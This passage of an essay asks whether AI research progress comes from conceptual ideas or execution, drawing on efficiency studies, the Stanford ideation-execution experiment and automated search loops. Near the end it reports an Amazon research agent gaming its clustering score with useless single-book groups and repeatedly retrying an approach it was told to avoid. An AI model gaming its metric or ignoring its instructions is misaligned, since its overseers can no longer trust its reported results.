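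### Why the two results differ

The MIT paper attributes most of the progress to one architecture, the transformer, while Patel and Han attribute most of it to data. The two results are compatible because the studies cover different changes. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it excludes the largest gain in the MIT analysis. They also searched for the best balance of model size and amount of training text for every combination, which removes the gain from rebalancing.

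The two studies broadly agree where they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that undoing four later refinements to the transformer reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33 in small models, and Patel and Han found that their whole set of recipe changes improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. The studies measure efficiency differently, but both figures are far below the hundreds-fold gain attributed to the transformer at 2023 compute budgets. Most of the progress in language models since 2012 therefore came from one conceptual discovery, although the progress since 2019 came mostly from finding, cleaning and selecting text, at least for small models.

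Only part of the 88% share that the MIT analysis attributes to two large changes came from conceptual discovery. The transformer belongs at the top of the novelty scale, but the rebalancing corrected a measurement rather than introducing a new kind of method. Kaplan's team had worked with small models, left some parameters out of the count and used an unsuitable learning-rate warmup, and it took more careful and expensive experiments to reveal the error. An AI system with good execution and experimental taste might have caught it.

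Data work also combines new ideas with tuning. Using Reddit votes as free judgments of quality was a new method, if a modest one, and so was training a classifier to predict which documents would help. Setting the classifier's threshold or the proportion of code in the mix is tuning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has observed that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different collections and comparing the results. If so, data, the largest source of gains in Patel and Han's study, is also one of the easier ones to automate.

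Doctors, scientists and other experts write questions and worked answers for models to learn from. Some progress comes from this data rather than from new ideas or tuning. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it from large laboratories. Millidge compares this work to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose builders tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. The comparison supports Sutton's complaint that language models rely on human knowledge.

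### How much compute explains

Efficiency gains can be large and still matter less than growth in training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effects of training compute, progress shared across the field, lasting advantages of particular developers, and factors specific to each model. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Shared progress over the period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

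Smaller models improved differently. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that models at the 90th percentile turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after adjusting for developer and release period. They suggest that experimentation, fine-tuning and specialization may explain the gap. Much of that is ordinary execution, and the 41-fold gap is several times larger than the gain from two years of shared progress.

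The remaining 10–20% understates what ideas contributed at the frontier, because every leading model in the sample already depended on the transformer, so its contribution is counted as part of the return on compute. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, 5,000 times more compute would cut the avoidable loss by about 55% for a transformer and 43% for an LSTM. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that scaling would have brought progress even with the older architecture, though the same result would have taken much more compute.

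Some new ideas don't show up in measures of efficiency. FlashAttention, a way of organizing the attention calculation around a chip's memory, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Training models to follow instructions made them far more useful without reducing the compute needed for pretraining. Patel and Han take a similar view of their own result, and think the main value of better model recipes was to keep larger runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming extremely slow, so that developers could use more compute.

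None of these decompositions properly measures reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches models to reason at length. This is their most important recent omission. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models also cost more to run. The method's value depended on earlier gains in scale and data. It would probably have failed on a model as small as GPT-2, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes. Millidge credits earlier improvements in data with making models good enough to get started.

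## Are research ideas plentiful and execution scarce?

The size of an efficiency gain doesn't show why nobody made the change sooner. A team may have had the idea for years but lacked the labor or computing power to test it, or it may have had plenty of both but no idea worth testing. If the first situation is more common, machines that execute well remove the main obstacle to progress. If the second is more common, they speed up the rest of the research, but a shortage of good ideas still limits progress.

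### Clark's case for perspiration

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI research is mostly execution. He describes a loop in which researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, such as the data or the compute, find an engineering fix for whatever breaks, and scale it again. Much of the remaining work is repeating earlier experiments with different settings. Intuition helps researchers choose which settings to vary, but software can make that choice too, as early programs that searched over network designs did. Clark calls this "meat and potatoes" work and borrows Thomas Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. He says that occasionally someone has an idea that makes training far more efficient, and gives the transformer and mixture of experts as examples.

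The evidence that AI is good at execution comes mostly from benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results, which means installing the right software, running the code and finding the answers in the output. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a model rewrites a small training program to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need an estimated four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

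Agents did less well on PostTrainBench, where they improve a small pretrained model by training it further. In April 2026 the best of them scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by professional teams. Clark still concludes that AI can automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. Even uncreative systems could then push the field forward, though more slowly than creative ones.

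Clark concedes in the essay that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. Because full automation may require such ideas, Clark gives it about a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and doesn't expect it a year sooner. In a reply to readers, Clark called the evidence for paradigm-shifting insight thin, but added that better engineering alone would change companies a great deal.

The few hopeful signs in the essay came from mathematics. A team had tried a Gemini model on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of them mildly interesting. That evidence went out of date within months. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that these systems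 can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry, and answers that they solved the problem without that ability.

Patel expects the missing ability to matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians value a conjecture mainly for the concepts it leads to. AI companies want to know whether a recipe trains a better model, and they don't care much about the theory. A machine that worked through thousands of unglamorous questions would do little for mathematical understanding but could be very valuable to an AI company.

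Edison's percentages, though, measure labor rather than value. Inventing the transformer took a tiny share of the hours people have spent on AI since 2012, yet Gundlach and colleagues attributed 72% of the efficiency gain they measured to it. Clark's description fits the years since 2019 much better, when most of the progress came from data and refinement, and recent years are probably the better guide to the next few. But all of that work went into improving an architecture that somebody had already invented.

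### Creativity as a shortcut

A reader with experience of AI research objected in the comments under Clark's essay that creativity is an extremely powerful shortcut through the huge space of possible designs. The reader granted that treating research as a pure search problem would get somewhere without taste, given enough compute, but argued that models without creativity would take over the junior researcher's work and speed up the field only modestly.

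Rough arithmetic shows how much computation a shortcut can save. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, which allow 2^20 combinations, or about a million. The SmolLM3 team tested its learning-rate schedules by running each for a day and a half on eight chips. Testing every combination that way would take about 300 million chip-hours, roughly 1,100 times as many as the model's main training run. If a researcher guesses ten of the choices correctly, 1,024 combinations remain, and testing them all would take about as many chip-hours as the main run.

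In practice nobody tests every combination. If the choices don't affect one another, 20 separate tests are enough, and a machine can run them all. Clark's loop assumes something like this, as do SmolLM3 and *Apertus*, which changed one thing at a time and kept what helped. The method fails when several changes help only in combination and each alone makes the system worse. Clark and the reader probably disagree mainly about how often that happens in AI, and neither offers a measurement.

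Another commenter disputed the division of labor, estimating that the best researchers spend about 20% of their time on execution and 80% on choosing what to execute. Owen's interviewees had reported almost the reverse, with engineering and debugging taking up most of their days. Both accounts could be accurate if researchers do much of their choosing while they write code and watch experiments fail. In that case, we can't tell whether choosing or execution is scarce from how researchers divide their time.

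### Could someone have invented the transformer in 2015?

Clark treats the transformer as a rare insight that the field may be able to do without. Patel goes further and uses it as an example of what machines could soon find for themselves. Patel compares AI research to the kind of mathematics AI now excels at, where persistence and a very wide knowledge of neighboring fields produce results that people missed. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, has a half-finished essay explaining how somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

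Most of the parts did exist. The table lists the three main ones.

| Ingredient | What it does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lets a network look directly at any word in a text | Translation, 2014 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output, so that very deep networks can still learn | Image recognition, December 2015 |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep them in a manageable range | Recurrent networks, July 2016 |

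Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which tend to lose the beginning of a long sentence by the time they reach the end. According to *Neuron Makers*, an online history of the field, Dzmitry Bahdanau added attention to such networks in 2014. The network still read in order, but it could look back at particular words while it wrote the translation. By 2017, Patel notes, many researchers had recognized that attention could help with parallel training and carry information across longer texts.

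*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) removed the recurrent network and kept attention, which had been an addition to it. The new network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called the query, the key and the value. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query q with the key k of every word in the text to get relevance scores. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. The weight on word i is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is how many numbers the query contains, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming extreme. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side.

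The rest of the design made this workable. The lecture slides *LLM History Series* describe six layers that encode the original sentence and another six that generate the translation, with residual connections and normalization throughout. Attention ignores word order, so without recurrence the network also needed a new signal for each word's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

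The new network scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, over two points better than any earlier system, including combinations of several models. The English-to-French version trained for 3.5 days on eight chips. That is a little more than twice as long as one SmolLM3 schedule test on the same number of chips, and chips were far slower in 2017. Evidently, the need for a large computing budget had not delayed the network's invention.

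Douglas's two years seem slightly too long. Two years before the paper came out in June 2017, neither residual connections nor layer normalization had been published, although each had a cruder precursor that an inventor might have used. All three ingredients in the table had been available together for only eleven months. Still, they came from different areas of the field, and people are slow to learn about work outside their own area, so a system that had read everything by the summer of 2016 would have had a real advantage.

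However, hindsight makes this sort of argument easy. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, an essay on the website gwern.net, outlines a tutorial that would derive the whole architecture step by step. It starts with counting short word sequences and adds each new part to fix a weakness in the previous version. The transformer seems obvious by the end, but the essay presents this as an imaginary history, written for teaching, and describes the real discovery as a huge amount of trial and error. The imaginary route also includes two designs, MLP-Mixer and dynamic convolutions, that researchers published only after the transformer. Even with those designs available, the essay describes the move to queries, keys and values as the trickiest step, and not an obvious one.

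A fairer test is to ask what else looked good at the time. Someone who surveyed the published techniques in spring 2017 had good reason to choose convolution. The best translation systems before the transformer were recurrent or convolutional, and most of the leading ones already added attention. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper, a team at Facebook published a translation network that combined convolutions with attention, residual connections and position signals. It beat the best recurrent systems and ran much faster. Dilated convolutions, which skip over words to cover long stretches of text in few layers, had also recently worked very well for generating speech.

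Nobody has counted the combinations that seemed equally promising, but a small example gives 32 designs. Each design uses one of four ways of passing information between words (recurrence, ordinary convolution, dilated convolution or attention alone) and can include or omit each of residual connections, normalization and position signals. At 3.5 days per design, a team with eight chips could have trained them all in under four months. An automated system could have done this easily, which supports Patel. But the list is short only because we now know which four choices to put on it. A researcher in 2016 could just as reasonably have varied the memory, the training objective or the way of splitting text into tokens, and every design would have needed careful tuning for the comparison to be meaningful.

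The transformer was also hard to reach by changing one thing at a time. Anyone who deleted recurrence from a 2014 translation network and changed nothing else would have removed its information about word order, seen the score collapse, and put the recurrence back. The deletion helped only when combined with position signals and a deep stack of attention layers. The reader's shortcut is most useful in this situation, and Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors, seems to have had one. *Neuron Makers* describes him as convinced that reading in sequence was unnecessary, and as telling everyone who would listen.

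The transformer's value wasn't clear even after it was published. Its inventors built it to beat the best translation systems, but Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that it then proved just as good at predicting text and generating images. Patel concludes that real advances in AI are general, so they show up on many measures and an automated researcher can hardly miss them. That seems right once an advance has been in use for a few years, but in 2017 the visible evidence was a couple of points on a translation test. The larger benefit grew with training compute, and according to the gwern.net essay, small-scale experiments probably wouldn't make it obvious even now.

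So a tireless system that had read widely might well have built a transformer some months early. It would then have had many promising designs, including the Facebook network, and would have had to choose which one to give a much larger budget.

### Trial before understanding

Researchers often can't explain why one design beats the others, even after testing them. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, tested changes to the part of each layer that processes words separately, after attention has mixed them. The usual version multiplies a word's list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer's variants replace the first matrix with two, apply the function to the results from one, and multiply those entry by entry with the results from the other. In the variant called SwiGLU, this first step is Swish(xW)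 ⊗ xV, where x is the word's list of numbers, W and V are the two matrices, ⊗ is the entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The variants worked better, and SwiGLU became a common choice in large language models. Shazeer's paper does not explain why they did better, saying only that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence," a line Morris (2026) quotes in *Zen and the Art of AI Research*.

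SwiGLU is good evidence for Clark and Patel's view. Shazeer combined a known kind of gate with a known function, ran the comparison and kept the winner. A machine could have done the same without an explanation of why SwiGLU works. Patel observes that deep learning has needed little new theory over the last decade and a half, and SwiGLU fits that description. But the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues showed that improvements of this kind tend to be small. A researcher could also make this change without altering the rest of the network.

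If theory doesn't tell researchers what will work, they have to rely on experience and tests. Morris, an AI researcher, gives reasons to distrust both. Many researchers who trained before very large models existed still like methods that work at small scale but that he thinks will obviously fail at large scale. He also warns that most good results come from measurement bugs. A lab that runs many more trials will get many more of these false successes, which someone will have to find.

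### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

Two controlled studies, both by the same three Stanford researchers, have compared human and machine research ideas. Both studies were in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. In the first, from 2024, 49 NLP researchers each wrote up an idea, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same seven topics. Then 79 researchers scored the proposals without knowing which ones people had written.

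The machine's proposals had been filtered before reviewers saw them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas with similar records. Only about 5% of the seeds were not duplicates, so the system produced far fewer distinct ideas than the 4,000 suggests. Reviewers still rated the machine's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts' ideas. The result attracted a lot of attention as a sign that language models could already do the creative part of research.

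But the reviewers had seen only proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out some of the ideas. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the first study, 19 from human experts and 24 from the machine. The researchers could choose a topic but not an idea, and they didn't know whether a person or the machine had written it. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each had three months and wrote a four-page paper, spending 103 hours on average. A new group of 58 reviewers, also unaware of the source, then wrote 181 reviews based on the papers and code.

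The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, but lower on all four afterward. Their scores fell significantly more on each one. The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, while that of the human ideas barely changed.

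The drop is better established than the final ranking. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. But four or five reviewers read each project, and a failed experiment lowers all their scores together. When each idea was given one average score, none of the final differences was statistically significant. The study therefore showed that the AI ideas' apparent lead disappeared once the ideas were tested, but not that human ideas were better.

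Poor execution doesn't seem to explain this. Reviewers gave both groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. People carrying out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas, but they also knew their topics slightly better. More likely, the two groups of reviewers were judging different things. Someone reading a proposal has to imagine whether the method would work, and a confident description helps, whereas the reader of a finished paper can look at the results. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites early studies that found a similar weakness, in which ideas from directly prompted models seemed highly novel but were often less feasible or less well grounded than human ones.

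The tournament may have made the drop larger. A system that picks the most impressive of many proposals will tend to pick ones that sound better than they are, and these are the ones that drop the most. The human experts each wrote up an idea of their own, and those ideas did not go through a tournament. If the tournament explains part of the drop, generating more ideas would make the drop larger unless the selection method also improved.

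Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the scores are weak evidence of how good machine ideas are in late 2026. The finding about reviewers should stay relevant longer. Si and colleagues compared each idea's score before execution with its score afterward and found only a weak correlation in most cases. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, meaning that the ideas reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to get lower excitement scores afterward. The human ideas kept their average score on three of the four measures, but this doesn't show that experts could tell which ideas would succeed, because some scores rose and others fell by enough to cancel out.

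Proposals are therefore plentiful. A model from 2024 could quickly write thousands, and about 200 per topic remained after duplicates were removed. Carrying out just 43 proposals took over 4,400 hours of skilled work. At that rate, one person would need about 70 years to carry out all the distinct proposals from the seven topics. Nobody could easily tell which proposals to try, and experts' opinions were a poor guide. Clark is right that execution is valuable, but much of its value comes from showing which ideas are good. Researchers who could reliably pick those ideas in advance would need far fewer experiments.

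## Can running many experiments in parallel replace conceptual insight?

If nobody can tell which proposals will work, one response is to test them all. AI systems now write code and launch experiments cheaply, so a laboratory with enough chips might find good methods this way, without anyone understanding in advance why they should work. Several groups tried this in 2026, mostly on small language models.

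### The search loop

The simplest version is autoresearch, which Karpathy released in March 2026. It gives a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) about 630 lines of code that train a small language model. A person writes the instructions in a separate text file, and the agent then repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change to the training code, such as a new optimizer setting or an extra layer.
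2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Score the model on how well it predicts text outside its training data.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise go back to the previous version.

Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* points out that the fixed time limit allows a fair comparison between very different changes. The score also doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

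*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that companies had been doing this for years with AutoML, which automatically searches over network designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older methods were useless by comparison, because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from previous experiments and look things up on the internet.

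AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps many versions of a program and asks language models for variations on the better ones. Engineers have used it to speed up low-level code for AI chips. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to research ideas. It followed the earlier Stanford experiment, in which AI ideas lost their lead over human ideas once people carried them out, but it used software to carry out the ideas. A language model proposed 50 or 80 ideas at once, wrote the code for each, and sent the experiments to a cluster of chips. In the next round, half the new ideas combined the strengths of earlier successes, and the other half had to differ from what the model had already tried. The share of ideas that built on successes grew in later rounds.

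### What the searches found

One of the two tasks Si and colleagues set was to improve a standard reinforcement learning method for teaching a small model mathematics. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford graduate course reached on the same problem. The winning recipe was the standard method with two corrections removed and the remaining settings carefully tuned.

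The other task came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human competitors had already reached 2.1 minutes. The new algorithms GPT-5 proposed did much worse on average than changes to existing settings, but one of them produced the best result. A search can benefit from trying ideas that usually fail because it only has to keep the ones that work.

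The AI company Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger attempt on another track of the competition, where contestants may change only the optimizer and closely related settings, and whoever reaches the target in the fewest training steps wins. Over two weeks, two commercial agents ran about 10,000 experiments. The better one, Claude Code, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. But it relied heavily on methods that people had posted. It found one of the most useful, Contra-Muon, only because it had stopped working and, when restarted, checked the competition's web page again. In a separate run, the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the starting point.

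One possible explanation was that the agents had focused too much on other people's entries. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, Prime Intellect therefore cut off internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the latest human record of 2,600. Even so, every winning ingredient resembled something already in the literature, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. The company could not tell whether this reflected a limit of the models or of the competition.

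Aiden, an agent from the company Weco, had similar results in Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best language model that fits in a 16-megabyte file. *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (Jiang, 2026), written by Aiden's developer, reports that the agent set seven records in 22 days, while the most successful human set three. Almost all of Aiden's ideas came from papers or other contestants. Some came from notes by people who had abandoned them as too hard to implement.

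The table places these finds on the scale of novelty.

| Search | Main finds | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, second round | Tuned settings, plus two network changes inspired by the NanoGPT speedrun | Tuning and recombination |
| Si and colleagues, mathematics task | A simplified known method with tuned settings | Mostly tuning |
| Si and colleagues, speedrun task | Several design changes together with averaging of saved models | Recombination |
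| Prime Intellect, May | A stack of published optimizer methods | Recombination |
| Prime Intellect, August | Optimizer methods resembling published ones | Recombination |
| Aiden | Published ideas made to fit a file-size limit | Recombination, with a little invention |

The first row comes from an exchange on the forum Hacker News in which achierius and karpathy (2026) discussed whether autoresearch does more than tune settings. Karpathy's examples were new code for that model, but he had told the agent to look at the speedrun for inspiration.

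People working on the same small problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, invented Muon, an optimizer that updates whole matrices at once. Large laboratories later adopted it. The competition therefore leaves some room for invention, which makes it harder to attribute the agents' lack of invention to the competition alone.

### The price of a trial

Whether running many experiments can make up for a shortage of good ideas depends on how often proposals work and how many resources each test takes. If a proposal succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent proposals all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this must fall to 0.05, which takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) trials, or roughly 3/p.

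Suppose one proposal in a thousand works for a team with little research taste, and one in a hundred for a team with good taste.

| Chance that a proposal works | Trials needed | Cost at $100 a trial | Cost at $1 million a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 3,000 | $300,000 | $3 billion |
| 0.01 | About 300 | $30,000 | $300 million |

Better taste saves about $270,000 if each trial costs $100, which is a small sum for a large AI company, but about $2.7 billion if each trial costs $1 million. Search can therefore replace taste when trials are cheap, but when they are expensive, even a modest ability to pick good ideas is extremely valuable.

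Both prices are realistic. Prime Intellect's 10,000 experiments in May used about 14,000 chip-hours, so at an assumed $3 per chip-hour the average experiment cost around $4. At the same rate, the main training run for SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, cost about $830,000.

The calculation assumes that each trial tests something new, but agents often repeat ideas. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran autoresearch for twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations. They told the agent not to retry training for 100 passes through the data, which had already failed, but it did so at least six times. When Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas, the average score rose but the best score did not, because the model learned to repeat simple ideas that reliably ran. In a batch of 128 proposals, the number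 that were versions of two common ideas rose from 51 at the start to 119 by the end, leaving far fewer than 128 independent attempts.

A large search also finds improvements that aren't real. Prime Intellect's August test trained each candidate record eight times and set a margin that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand attempts. If one in a thousand proposals were a real improvement, a search through 3,000 would still turn up about three lucky passes along with three real improvements. A team can tell them apart by testing all six again, which is easy when a test costs a few dollars.

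Chandran and colleagues ran two systems and used a different method on each, because a trial on one cost about 760 times as much as a trial on the other. On the cheaper system, the agent tried a change and undid it if it failed. On the more expensive one, a single run took 9 to 19 hours on several chips, so a second AI model checked the code before anything ran. They added this check after a bug left one chip doing the work of several for over ten hours.

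### When small tests mislead

Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to get around the cost problem by letting swarms of agents tune small models and promoting the most promising ideas to larger ones. Suppose a team tests every proposal for $100 and gives the best 1% a $1 million trial. The average cost per proposal is then $10,100. If one proposal in a thousand is good and always passes the small test, 3,000 proposals are still enough, and the total cost falls from $3 billion to about $30 million. If the small test misses half the good ideas, the total doubles to about $61 million.

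But if results on the small test are unrelated to performance at full scale, a good idea has the same 1% chance of promotion as a bad one. The team then needs 300,000 proposals and spends $3 billion, as much as it would have spent without the small tests.

Scale-dependent improvements make this last case more likely, because their advantage is smallest in the small models that take the least compute to test. A team could test each idea at several sizes and look for an advantage that grows, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they compared transformers with older networks. This takes more compute, and a small error in the estimated growth becomes a large one at full scale.

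The evidence is mixed on whether improvements found in small experiments carry over to larger models. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over to a larger but still small model, and Muon carried over to very large models. Si and colleagues did not test their best recipes at larger scale. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its speedrun experiments would help in real training.

### Steps that have to come in order

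More machines allow more experiments at once, but some experiments are worth running only after an earlier one has finished. Si and colleagues compared three rounds of 80 ideas, in which GPT-5 could learn from earlier results, with up to 240 ideas it proposed without feedback. For the same number of ideas, GPT-5 did clearly better with feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 continued to improve over ten rounds of feedback, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon leveled off.

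One of Aiden's records shows why order matters. The agent took a new form of attention from a paper. This improved the model but made the file too large, and compressing the file erased almost all of the gain. Later, another contestant posted a better way of splitting text into tokens. Aiden added this to its earlier work and set a record after about five days of experiments. Launching a thousand copies on the first day wouldn't have supplied the other contestant's idea. In Prime Intellect's August runs, once single changes had stopped working, Claude Fable 5 also began testing pairs of changes that hurt the model separately but improved it together.

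Such a search takes at least the number of rounds multiplied by the length of one run. Ten rounds of the 25-minute runs that Si and colleagues used take a little over four hours, plus the time to write the code. Ten rounds of month-long runs take most of a year, no matter how many run in parallel. A laboratory can shorten the search only by making each run faster or by learning more from each result, so that it needs fewer rounds.

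### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics shows what search can do when testing is very fast, as it is when a computer checks a formal proof. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with Patel from early in this wave of results, the mathematician said that AI had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős. In systematic studies, the success rate on any one problem was only 1% or 2%, but AI could attempt all of them and people noticed the successes. Tao thought most of the easy problems had already been solved. He compared the systems to robots that could jump higher than any person but couldn't hold on partway up a cliff and jump again from there.

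AI solved hard problems sooner than this suggested. In May 2026 it disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart, and in August OpenAI published ten proofs in mathematics and computer science. In September AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents found the solution. If they all worked throughout, that is about a century of agent time. None of them had to wait for a language model to finish training before taking the next step.

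In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, written shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, Ord argues that proof is only one part of mathematics. The number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out if it worked through them all. Mathematicians somehow find important questions without listing the unimportant ones.

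By Ord's rough count, if a statement takes 100 bits to write down, asking whether it is true already supplies 99 of them, and the answer supplies only one. This measures what it takes to specify a result rather than how hard it is to prove, but it explains how a good question can be half the work or more. Ord values new fields even more highly. Someone could have explained the key ideas of curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for about two thousand years.

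Such ideas are also hard to score. The main example in *Grant Sanderson*, Patel's interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, is group theory, the study of symmetry. Évariste Galois developed its central ideas while working on equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel had already proved that no general formula for them exists, so the theory's value lay elsewhere. The academy rejected Galois's papers, and mathematicians took about a century to agree on the theory's importance. Tao gave the example of Copernicus's model, which had the planets moving in circles around the sun and initially predicted their positions less accurately than the old Earth-centered model.

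Patel replies to Ord that AI companies care more about measured results than theory. This is persuasive for much of AI research, because researchers already know to ask whether a change trains a better model.

But Ord's counting argument applies to the changes themselves. There are far too many ways to edit 630 lines of code for an agent to try them all, and most random edits would break the program. Karpathy's agent succeeded with about 3% of its experiments because the language model had learned from decades of human research which edits were sensible. When Prime Intellect required ideas from outside that research, the agents found nothing that helped. One unsuccessful run can't show that the success rate was zero. If one new idea in a thousand works, 1,000 trials still have a 37% chance of producing nothing. Still, the result suggests that current systems owe much of their success rate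 to insights people have already had.

Nobody knows how far those insights can advance the field. Patel asked Tao how much mathematics would gain if somebody applied every known technique to every open problem, and Tao replied that there wasn't enough data to say. The speedrun results suggest that small language models still have a good deal to gain from combining known methods.

### Who chooses the measure?

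Karpathy claims that a swarm of agents can improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that defining the measure is the hard part, because people have to turn a vague goal into something a machine can improve without gaming it. Wu considers this most of the work of building general AI, and thinks Patel skipped over it by assuming that AI would automate the data too.

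Patel answered that AI research already has good proxies for general progress that can be checked automatically. The main one is held-out loss, the prediction error on text kept out of training. Patel regards it as more than a proxy because pretraining directly aims to reduce prediction error. Other candidates are how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on text written before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel also argues that most publicly known improvements in training data came from better filtering and machine-written text, which AI researchers can develop without being experts in the subjects the text covers.

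Held-out loss works well for comparing optimizers or network designs trained on the same text, but it must be protected from leaks. During early development, the search by Si and colleagues several times produced models that could look ahead at the words they were supposed to predict. Revealing only one word at a time in the final test fixed this. Jiang describes a similar case in fraud detection, where loosely organized code let information from the test data leak into training 13 times. The leaks stopped after the team reorganized the code to keep test and training data separate.

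Choosing data is harder to score this way. A model trained on news articles will predict other news articles well, so the score depends on which text the developers hold out. Patel and Han replaced loss with benchmarks, but someone still has to decide what the model should be good at, which is the kind of decision Wu has in mind.

Amazon's experience supports Wu more strongly. One of its systems sorted books into nested groups, and the agent's score depended on how similar the books within each group were. The agent raised its score by creating more and more groups, until many of the smallest held a single book and were useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues added a limit and further measures, but in 15 runs and over 150 experiments the agent never met all three main targets at once. They concluded that the targets conflicted, so more searching would not have helped and a person had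 to reconsider what the system was for.

Patel's more ambitious proxies avoid some of this, since it would be hard to derive general relativity by exploiting a loophole. But they are much less useful for guiding a search. To test a new learning algorithm on relativity, a team would have to train a large model from scratch on old text, an experiment in the table's million-dollar column. Nearly every early attempt would fail completely, and an agent couldn't tell from identical failures which change had brought it closer.

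## Can AI agents carry out an open-ended research project?

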